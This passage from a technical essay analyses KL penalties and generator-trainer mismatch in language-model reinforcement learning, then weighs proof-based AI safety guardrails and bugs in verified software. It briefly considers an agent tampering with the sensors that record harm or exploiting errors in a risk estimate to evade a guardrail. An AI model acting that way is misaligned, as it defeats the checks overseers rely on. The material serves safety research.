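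*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also reports that the K3 term in DeepSeek's original algorithm causes noisy updates that build up and destabilize training, particularly when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. The paper corrects this by multiplying K3 by PPO's probability ratio. The ratio is 1 at the first step of an update, so the penalty's value stays the same, but its gradient changes because the software now differentiates the ratio as well. This supplies the missing first term of the product rule. In the two-token example, the gradient becomes 0.198. The corrected penalty still ignores each token's effect on later ones.

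Putting K1 in the reward also causes a problem in GRPO, which normally subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this normalization changes the objective when the reward includes the penalty. If every answer in a group is correct, for instance, their rewards differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so even a tiny penalty influences the update as much as a difference between right and wrong answers.

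Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed with this combination. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using advantage formulas that don't divide by the standard deviation, so their recommendation of K1 in the reward does not carry over to standard GRPO. Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantage from the original reward, then subtract β times the sum of K1 over the current token and all later ones. This gives each token the correct gradient of the penalty, including the token's effect on the rest of the answer. In their main experiment with a large model, this method solved more problems within 16 attempts than the usual penalties in the loss, and the policy drifted less.

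All of these derivations assume on-policy data. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* page warns that K3 does not estimate the divergence on tokens from any other source, even when it is used only as a measurement. Generating the tokens with separate software can make them off-policy.

### What training libraries do now

Several popular libraries now leave the penalty out unless the user asks for it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page for its TRL library still gives the formula with K3 in the loss, but β is 0 by default. The page cites studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO and says that omitting it is common practice. A separate option, listed in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, turns on DeepSeek's correction. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also gives a default of 0, and notes that this makes training faster and saves memory because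 the program doesn't load a reference model. Shah and colleagues report that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated in October 2026, also has the KL loss off by default. For GRPO, however, it tells users to turn the loss on and lists K3 with β = 0.001. A user who follows these settings gets the reversed penalty. The library offers a simple fix: choosing "k3+" instead keeps K3 as the measured value but uses the gradient of K2.

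Good evidence supports dropping the penalty when a program can check the answers. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the model trained without a penalty was best at predicting the inputs and outputs of computer code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. But when Shah and colleagues trained on answers from out-of-date versions of the policy, which is common in large training runs, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

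Some recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Liu and colleagues credit this approach with making long training runs work. It also weakens the safety guarantee, because each replacement allows another factor of e^(1/β) relative to the original model.

Leaving the penalty out removes the mismatch between the objective and the code, but it also removes any limit on how common a rare answer can become, so training relies entirely on the reward being right. That is easier to accept when the reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic than when it comes from a network that predicts human approval. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from both kinds of reward in a single training stage, and its developers report that different domains needed penalties of different strengths.

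## Training language models with two copies of the policy: when on-policy data is not on-policy

The gradient of the KL penalty is correct only if the policy being trained generated the answers. In most large training runs, a second copy of that policy generates them in different software, and the two copies assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The improvement theorem assumes a single policy, so its guarantee does not hold when the copies differ, even for an algorithm that otherwise follows the theorem.

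### Why there are two copies

Training alternates between writing answers and computing gradients from them. Writing is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, while the gradient calculation can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Most systems therefore write the answers with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang (the *generator*) and compute the gradients with a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron (the *trainer*).

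Rounding is one reason the two programs disagree. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 gives 256. Adding two 1s to 256 one at a time therefore gives 256, while adding the 1s together first gives 258. Hardware usually keeps more digits while it adds, but the order still changes the result slightly, and a language model adds up thousands of terms at every layer. Some generators also use coarser formats, such as the 8-bit FP8, to save time.

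The order of addition depends on *kernels*, the small routines that run on graphics processors, and generators and trainers usually use different ones. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* explains that even the same kernel may split up a sum differently when the number of answers in the batch changes.

A tiny rounding error can have a large effect in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many subnetworks called experts. Each layer sends a token only to the few experts with the highest scores, so if two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the token goes to. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) describes a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other.

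The weights can also differ. Many systems let the generator keep producing text with old weights while the trainer updates its own copy, so that expensive hardware doesn't sit idle.

The average disagreement is small, but it accumulates over an answer. With an FP8 generator, Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap of about 0.02 per token between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Over a long answer the gap totaled 8.9, so one program assigned the whole answer a probability about 7,000 times as high as the other did.

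### The condition that fails

The 2015 theorem guarantees improvement only because its lower bound starts at the old policy's true return, which requires that the old policy collected the data.

We call the generator's copy of the old policy μ and the trainer's copy π. In PPO and GRPO, the denominator of the probability ratio is each token's probability under the old policy, and programs get it in one of two ways. With *recomputation*, the trainer calculates this probability again, so the ratio compares the new policy with π. But the answers came from μ, so the surrogate averages over data from the wrong policy.

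With *bypass*, the program uses the probability the generator recorded, so the ratio compares the new policy with μ, as the theorem requires. However, the trainer's policy already differs from μ before the first update, so the lower bound starts below the true return. An update can therefore raise the bound while lowering the return. The bound also applies to the trainer's version of the new policy, but the generator's version will produce the next batch.

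A two-token example shows how training on the generator's data distorts an update. Suppose the trainer gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the KL penalty example, and the generator gives them 0.88 and 0.12. The gradients of ln π with respect to the first token's logit are again 0.1 and −0.9. They average to zero over tokens sampled from the trainer, so an advantage that both tokens share has no effect. Over tokens sampled from the generator, they average to −0.02. If the answer is going well and both tokens have an advantage of +1, training lowers the first token's logit and pulls the trainer toward the generator. If both have an advantage of −1, training pushes the two further apart. Neither movement depends on which token is better. Marek and Ryabinin, who identified this effect in 2026, call it *drift*.

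### Error bounds that grow with the length of the answer

Language model training usually doesn't discount rewards, so the answer length T, in tokens, plays the role of 1/(1 − γ) in the original bound. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate how far the surrogate can then be from the true value when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Let δ be the largest KL divergence between the generator's old policy and the trainer's new one at any point in any answer. By the same steps as in the 2015 proof, the chance that the two policies' answers have diverged before token t is at most (t − 1)√(δ/2). Over an answer of T tokens, the surrogate's errors add up to at most T(T − 1)δ, so doubling the answer's length roughly quadruples the bound on the total error.

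The tighter bounds limit the accumulated divergence more carefully. KL divergences add up along an answer, so the total before token t is at most (t − 1)δ. Pinsker's inequality then gives √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows with the square root of t. Someone who also knows the divergence between whole answers can use it for every token, and the bound then grows only in proportion to T.

The table gives the values for T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001. D, the KL divergence between whole answers, is 0.01. The last row uses total variation distances instead, 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for whole answers.

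| Growth with length | Formula | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| T² | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| T^1.5 | (4/3)T^1.5 δ | 35.0 |
| T, from KL divergence | 2T√(δD) | 8.2 |
| T, from total variation | 4T × 0.005 × 0.05 | 4.1 |

Li, Liu and colleagues call the first bound vacuous because the maximum reward is 1, and describe their own guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long answers. By the same standard, every bound in the table is vacuous. The surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to certify an improvement. No policy can gain more than 1, so any such prediction would be wrong by more than 3. At this δ, the T^1.5 bound falls below 1 only for answers shorter than about 380 tokens.

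### Masking whole answers

The same paper proposes *Trust Region Masking*, in which the trainer compares its probabilities with the generator's over the whole vocabulary at every token. If the KL divergence exceeds δ at any token, the trainer leaves the whole answer out of the update. Removing only that token would leave the two policies as far apart as before.

The guarantee assumes that the divergence is at most δ at every point the policy could reach, including those in answers it has not generated. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if this assumption is true, no answer exceeds the threshold and masking removes nothing, whereas if it is false, masking removes some answers but the bound no longer applies. Masking can therefore reveal that the assumption is false and protect training from extreme updates, but it can't make the guarantee hold.

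They recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a check on the assumption. This threshold is lenient, because by their own argument a single rejected answer disproves the assumption. They also offer a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption, which subtracts the share of rejected answers, among other terms, from the predicted gain. If 30% of answers are rejected, that term alone lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1.

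The rule also favours short answers. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, about 4% of 400-token answers fail the test, compared with about a third of 4,096-token answers. In mathematics, harder problems often need longer answers. The paper suggests variants that average the error over the length of the answer, though most have weaker guarantees.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, masking kept training stable, while adding PPO's clipping to token-level importance weights made training less stable. The threshold was 0.05, 500 times the value in the table. With this threshold and the other figures unchanged, the KL version of the bound that grows with T is about 183. The experiments are therefore evidence that discarding outliers helps, but the theorem does not explain why.

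### Clipping with a large vocabulary

PPO's clipping has a further weakness when a policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the probability ratio depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with.

Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, far outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, although the change involves only about a thousandth of the total probability. Another update lowers a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so it isn't clipped, even though it moves 0.19 of the total probability to other tokens. Clipping can therefore block a harmless change and allow one almost 200 times as large.

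Mismatch between the two programs makes this worse. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, with identical weights in both programs, the ratios for rare tokens varied widely, while the total variation distance stayed fairly stable. Some tokens can therefore exceed the clipping limit before training has changed the weights.

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a limit on an estimate of the divergence. In the simplest version, the estimate is the absolute difference between the trainer's new probability for the sampled token and the generator's old one. If the difference is too large and the update would increase it, the program ignores that token. This estimate can miss a change that involves only other tokens, as PPO's ratio does at the three-way fork. In their tests, a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, so the omission did little harm.

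They also prove two improvement bounds. One grows with T², like the classical bound. The other subtracts a penalty of 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation distances over an answer, where ξ is the largest absolute reward. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so the penalty is always at least twice the predicted gain, and the bound can't guarantee any improvement. As with Trust Region Masking, the evidence for the method is experimental.

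### Which policy should anchor the trust region

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve all of them. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate, and the disagreement between generator and trainer grew as they collapsed. The new method came close to a perfect score.

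They then changed only the *anchor*, the old policy from which the program measures distance. Training stayed stable when they anchored the trust region to the generator's recorded probabilities, but collapsed when they anchored it to probabilities that the trainer had recomputed, a common practice in open-source software. This agrees with the theorem, which measures distance from the policy that collected the data. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

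To find out which updates caused training to collapse, they started from an unstable method and blocked as few updates as possible. They prevented the collapse by ignoring only tokens with a negative advantage whose probability under the new trainer policy was at least 0.5 lower than under the old generator policy. These tokens accounted for no more than 0.5% of updates. Training still collapsed when they raised the threshold to 0.8, or when they kept it at 0.5 but measured the drop from the recomputed probabilities.

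Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing a token the model considers likely may corrupt what the model has learned. Their measure cannot separate that explanation from mismatch, because a gap of 0.5 may come from an update that moved the policy too far or from a routing error that existed before the update. The recomputed anchor hides the second kind of gap, so its failure suggests that mismatch accounts for at least some of the harmful cases.

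### A reference run without mismatch

These experiments compare corrections for mismatch with each other, but not with a run without mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* (May 2026) adds that comparison. It introduces VeXact, a generator that shares its model code and kernels with the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, so its token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

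The first experiment used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that takes one step per batch and has no clipping to complicate the results. With the ordinary vLLM generator, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters improved at first, but after step 280 its score on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact instead, the score rose to 0.534.

The second experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tried both recomputation and bypass. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it declined to about 0.4. VeXact was also more stable in tests with other random seeds and a Llama model.

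The usual warning signs were unreliable. During the first 700 steps with recomputation, the estimated KL divergence between successive policies looked almost the same as in the healthy VeXact run, even though the reward was already falling. With recomputation, the estimate compares two of the trainer's own policies, so it can't detect that the generator has moved away from both.

Bypass anchors the ratio to the generator and still fails, which seems to conflict with the finding of Qi and colleagues. One likely reason is that the bypass runs used ordinary ratio clipping, which handles rare tokens badly. The VeXact paper also suggests that the trainer improves its own copy of the policy, but some of the improvement is lost when the generator loads the new weights. After an update, tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. In the first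 ten steps of a small experiment to check this, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way without VeXact, and none did with it.

This is the strongest evidence that mismatch can cause collapse by itself, because only the generator changed. However, all the tasks were in mathematics, and the results don't show how often mismatch causes other training runs to fail.

### Improving the policy that people use

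In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (June 2026), Liang, Tang and colleagues argued that most work on mismatch aims to improve the training copy of the policy, when it should aim to improve the inference engine's copy, which produces the answers users receive. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) makes the same argument.

Liang and colleagues divide the improvement in the generator's policy, from μ to μ′, into three parts:

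$$J(\mu')-J(\mu) = [J(\mu')-J(\pi')] + [J(\pi')-J(\pi)] + [J(\pi)-J(\mu)],$$

where J is expected reward and π′ is the trainer's new policy. An ordinary improvement theorem concerns only the middle part. Suppose the trainer's version would improve from 60% to 62% correct, while the generator's shortfall grows from one percentage point to four. The theorem holds, but users see accuracy fall from 59% to 58%.

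Their algorithm first updates the trainer, using importance weights to correct for the generator's probabilities. It then loads the new parameters into the generator, has the generator answer a set of validation problems, and estimates how far the generator's policy falls short of the trainer's. If the estimated shortfall is too large, the algorithm restores the previous parameters.

The second step uses an estimate that takes less computation than directly comparing the new generator with the old one. A single update changes accuracy very little, so a direct comparison would need a very large sample. At around 60% correct, distinguishing a gain of a tenth of a percentage point from chance takes roughly two million independent answers from each policy. Liang and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee of improvement.

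They tested it with an FP8 generator, which makes the mismatch large. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 66.7% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for standard GRPO, and was the only one in the main comparison that did not later degrade. The first step alone reached 65.4%. The second alone prevented collapse but reached only 62.8%, because it can only reject bad updates, not propose better ones. Training still collapsed when 67% of updates were rejected at random, although the second step had kept it stable while rejecting 54%.

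The same problem can arise after training, because a company may serve the model with different software or in a lower-precision format than the generator used. Even a proved improvement in μ′ would then not apply to the policy its customers use.

### Removing the mismatch

Identical kernels are the most complete remedy for numerical mismatch. If the generator also has the current weights, they restore the theorem's condition that the old policy collected the data. The guarantee still does not hold, because GRPO relies on clipping and takes steps far too large for the bound. The usual objection to identical kernels is that they are slower, since a fixed order of addition rules out many optimizations, but the VeXact paper cites newer kernels that recover much of the lost speed.

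Higher precision is easier to adopt. FP16 uses the same 16 bits as BF16 but devotes three more of them to precision, so it covers a smaller range of values. With FP16, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 is 258 in either order. Qi and colleagues recommended FP16 in an earlier paper, and other groups have also found that it makes training more stable. FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, and it doesn't fix stale weights.

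Using the same number format in both programs can matter more than using a precise one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with BF16 training and FP8 generation, the mismatch gets worse as mixture-of-experts models get larger. Using FP8 for both effectively removed the part of the mismatch caused by the different formats and made training faster and more stable.

Routing replay addresses only the choice of experts. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this should help. In an ordinary model, the measured differences between the two programs were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few were extremely large, and these became more common when the programs chose different experts at more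 layers. But replay is not essential for stability. In Qi and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, their method without replay outperformed the older algorithms with it, and adding replay improved the results further.

### Correcting for the mismatch

The other remedies leave the mismatch in place and adjust the update. One is to multiply each token's gradient by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's. This corrects, on average, for sampling that token from the wrong policy, but not for sampling the earlier tokens from it. According to Li and Liu (2025), the remaining error can grow with T².

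Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in an answer removes that error but can make the estimate extremely noisy. Li and Liu show that the variance can grow like (1 + χ²)^T, where T is the number of tokens and χ² is the average squared difference between a token's ratio and 1. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, this factor is about 40 if the ratios typically differ from 1 by 3%, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ if they typically differ by 10%.

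*Truncated importance sampling* limits the noise by capping each weight, often at 2. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025) proposed it as a simple fix and found that it kept training stable even with a low-precision generator. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, truncation made training collapse sooner. They suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, whose weights vary the most, and so limits what the model learns from them.

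Yu and colleagues propose capping the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ is a setting, so the cap is stricter for likely tokens. They chose this form because they found that the typical size of the disagreement in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), hardly depends on p, and a given disagreement in log-odds changes the ratio a lot when p is small and very little when p is near 1. They prove that the cap keeps the noise bounded but adds some bias. Training with it gave the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

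Even this correction needed an adjustment that its derivation does not include. For tokens with p very close to 1, the cap was narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, so the program was correcting for its own rounding errors. Setting a minimum width for the cap raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

Li, Zhou and Lan show that the best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, with either an FP8 generator or one that kept its initial weights throughout. The table gives the accuracy on test puzzles and the distance from on-policy training, where 1 is the typical distance between two independent on-policy runs. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. *Score centering*, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient that the generator's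 probabilities produce at each token.

| Correction | FP8: distance | FP8: accuracy | Stale: distance | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping, recomputed anchor | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Truncated weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.50 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights and centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.10 | 32.0% |

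Score centering alone matched on-policy accuracy when the mismatch came from FP8 rounding, but it fell far behind methods that include importance weights when the mismatch came from stale model weights. The paper attributes this difference to feedback. The rounding error stays about the same size, so it adds a similar bias at every step. The error from stale weights grows as the trainer's policy changes, and the resulting bias changes that policy further.

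Importance weights interrupt this loop only while the ratios stay close to 1. On a larger model, truncated importance weights stopped working at step 11, when the *effective sample size* (the number of equally weighted tokens that would give an equally precise estimate) fell below half the batch. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the new model weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold, which prevented collapse on that model. Never updating the generator in 40 steps is an extreme case, but the results explain how two groups can test the same correction and reach opposite conclusions.

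Combining remedies worked best in the VeXact experiments. Training that both truncated the weights and rejected whole answers closely tracked the zero-mismatch run. Rejection worked better when it depended only on the disagreement at the old weights than when it also included the latest update. Developers without a zero-mismatch run for comparison would have to set the thresholds by trial and error. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-V3.2 also masks whole answers. Their own version of the rule uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so long answers are not automatically at a disadvantage.

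### Disagreement about the cause of collapse

Liu, Li and colleagues began to suspect the software after gradients suddenly exploded in four training runs on a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the runs reused each batch for several updates, while others were supposed to be on-policy. Because the on-policy runs failed too, the algorithm itself was a less likely cause.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the mismatch rises during training along with gradient noise, and they dispute the idea that it is a fixed numerical error. In the 2026 version, they report that smaller updates suppress it. In their view, optimization moves the weights into regions where the two programs' outputs differ more, so the remedy is to lower the learning rate as training continues.

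This can be reconciled with the nearly constant FP8 error that Li, Zhou and Lan measured, because an error that is constant early in training may still grow later. They kept their runs to 40 steps to avoid collapse, whereas the VeXact comparison took hundreds of steps to go wrong. Liang and colleagues also saw mismatch grow over longer runs with an FP8 generator.

The VeXact results are evidence that noisy gradients alone do not explain the collapse. The VeXact runs used the same algorithm and settings as the vLLM runs but did not collapse, so the failure in those experiments required mismatch. A lower learning rate may still delay the failure by slowing the growth of the mismatch. In Liang and colleagues' tests, reducing the learning rate raised the 4-billion-parameter model's best average accuracy from 64.4% to 65.7%, but its performance still deteriorated as training continued.

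## How much trust a proof earns for a safety method

The VeXact experiments restored one condition of the improvement theorem, and training stopped collapsing. Other conditions still failed, so the guarantee still did not apply. A theorem can therefore help an engineer even when its guarantee doesn't apply to the engineer's program. Whether that is enough for a safety method depends on what the proof is for.

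### Design guide or assurance

On one view, a theorem is a design guide, and only measured behaviour shows whether a program is safe. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* supports the first half of this view when it defends the study of idealized simulators, which return a fresh sample for any state and action, partly because they help researchers "distill core design principles". The language model experiments are good evidence that theorems can guide design. The product rule showed which placements of the KL penalty would fail, and the improvement theorem pointed to the right anchor for the trust region.

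Measurements, like proofs, hold only under certain conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably low, but only on similar roads with similar traffic. If other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the old figure may no longer hold. Even in unchanged conditions, a car that fails on average three times per million miles would have a 5% chance of passing this test.

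Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee that covers the AI system along with the hardware and software around it. On this view, a theorem about an algorithm on paper gives no assurance until someone extends it to the running program, as Kohlen and colleagues did for most of a model checker.

The choice between these views matters most when a single failure is unacceptable, because an engineer then can't measure safety by counting failures.

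### Castro's case for documenting the gap

Castro is less concerned with proofs than with whether results on one task carry over to another. Castro argues that researchers have an incentive to report high scores, so they neglect how the code corresponds to the algorithm and, even more, how the benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem.

Atari games show how weak the second link is. The usual software repeats each chosen action for four frames and shows the agent a stack of four processed images. Changing either number changes scores a lot, which suggests that a single screen is not a state in the mathematical sense. Software libraries also differ on whether losing a life ends an episode. By default it does in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium, so two groups can test the same algorithm on the same game with different transition probabilities.

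Castro makes six recommendations:

1. State how the implementation corresponds to the formalism.
2. Report the discount factors used in training and in evaluation.
3. Justify the length of the experiment.
4. Tune on one set of environments and evaluate on another.
5. Analyse games individually instead of relying on averages.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied and easy to extend, and that nobody designed to suit a particular method.

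Publishing the code, library versions and all settings would help with the first.

Following the second recommendation would have exposed the mismatch between discounted and undiscounted cost in the Safety Gym test of CPO. But documentation doesn't restore a guarantee, and later authors may ignore it, as some ignored the departures listed in the TRPO paper.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

Some safety proposals for advanced AI also rest on proofs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. Unlike a shield, it doesn't need a correct model of the world in advance. It considers many *theories*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a *posterior*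 probability as data arrive.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\in S_\alpha} P(\text{harm}\mid\tau),$$

where τ* is the true theory and S_α is the set of plausible ones. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time.

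The proof is short. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average. So the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the posterior stays above α, so the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the highest prediction in that set is at least as high as the true theory's.

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a new corridor, and three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Under these theories, the probability of a collision is 0.001, 0.05 and 0.40, respectively. The weighted average is 0.013. With α = 0.05, the first two theories are plausible and the bound is 0.05. With α = 0.01, the third is also plausible and the bound rises to 0.40.

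To choose α, the user needs to know the prior of the true theory, even though nobody has identified that theory. SafeOpt's norm limit has a similar problem. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee would require α to be below one in 100 million. Any theory with a posterior of one in 100 million could then block an action if the action were certain to cause harm under that theory. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no value of α provides the guarantee.

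The data requirements are milder. One version assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution and doesn't specify how many are enough. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce such samples. The bound above avoids both problems, but it still requires the true theory to have generated the data, which can fail to hold if the agent tampers with the sensors that record harm. Until the sensors fail, the data can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the sensors recorded harm", and afterwards they favour the wrong theory. A small α keeps both theories plausible before the failure, so the guardrail could block the first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the true theory.

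Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a toy problem with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. Under the theorem, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With middling values, the guardrail did about as well as one that uses the weighted average. Those useful values were probably far above 0.00005, in which case they had no guarantee. With large values, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

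A correct bound on each action doesn't limit the total risk either. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10% per action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

The toy problem is small enough to calculate every posterior exactly. A real system would have to approximate the posteriors, probably with a neural network, and then search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm, which Bengio and colleagues consider much harder. Small errors in the posteriors can change the bound substantially. If a network estimated the third corridor theory's posterior as 0.005 instead of 0.02, that theory would no longer count as plausible at α = 0.01, and the bound would fall from 0.40 to 0.05. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem and warn that the agent might learn to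 exploit mistakes in the risk estimate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a broader research program. A guaranteed safe system has a *world model* that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the specification holds in the world model or bounds the probability that it fails.

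The verifier can check a finished system, or each of its outputs, however developers trained it. A sloppy training program would therefore not void a guarantee about the finished system, whereas it could void the guarantees of TRPO and CPO, which depend on every update following the theory. The guarantee about the finished system depends instead on an accurate world model, a correct specification and a working verifier.

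Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three provide strong guarantees. A method that covers every case only if it runs forever is not in the top three, and by the same standard neither would be value iteration with its usual stopping rule.

Advocates of proofs argue partly from the failures of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Advocates also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The bridge example supports theory in general more than formal proof, since engineers also rely on safety margins, inspections and tested materials.

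Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can be weak over many steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

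The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might still be unable to inspect such a model, and a verifier might be unable to reason about it. The paper doubts that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. It suggests allowing for a range of human behaviour instead, which makes the model easier to trust but the specification harder to satisfy.

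Defenders of safety proofs argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true.

The specification is similarly difficult to get right. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal definition, and a measurable substitute may stop correlating with harm once a capable system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches also need a formal objective, and that AI could help write and criticize specifications. But a specification error does more damage to a method chosen mainly for its guarantee.

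The program is most convincing for narrow tasks, such as its example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because the specification is far simpler than a definition of harm. Even for the synthesizer, the proof would have to cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines.

### Bugs in verified systems

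Formally verified software offers some evidence about how such guarantees work in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of testing and code review.

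| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server. For example, Verdi relied on one operating system call to return a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces. Another crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

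IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable exactly-once execution, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to include it, so a user who assumed the proof guaranteed it would have been mistaken.

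The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the theorem prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed verification, even if the program asserted something false. The prover in the official download did crash, because it came with incompatible library files.

Verification still worked well where it applied. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users, but they offer a good explanation for the difference. A verified component can violate its intended specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or verifier hides it. The connecting code has no such second check. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had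 no bugs in that code.

### When AI writes the proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialist work of verification. Language models can now write machine-checked proofs, so the effort required is becoming a weaker excuse for leaving code unverified. An obvious candidate for verification is the code that merges end components in the model checker mcsta.

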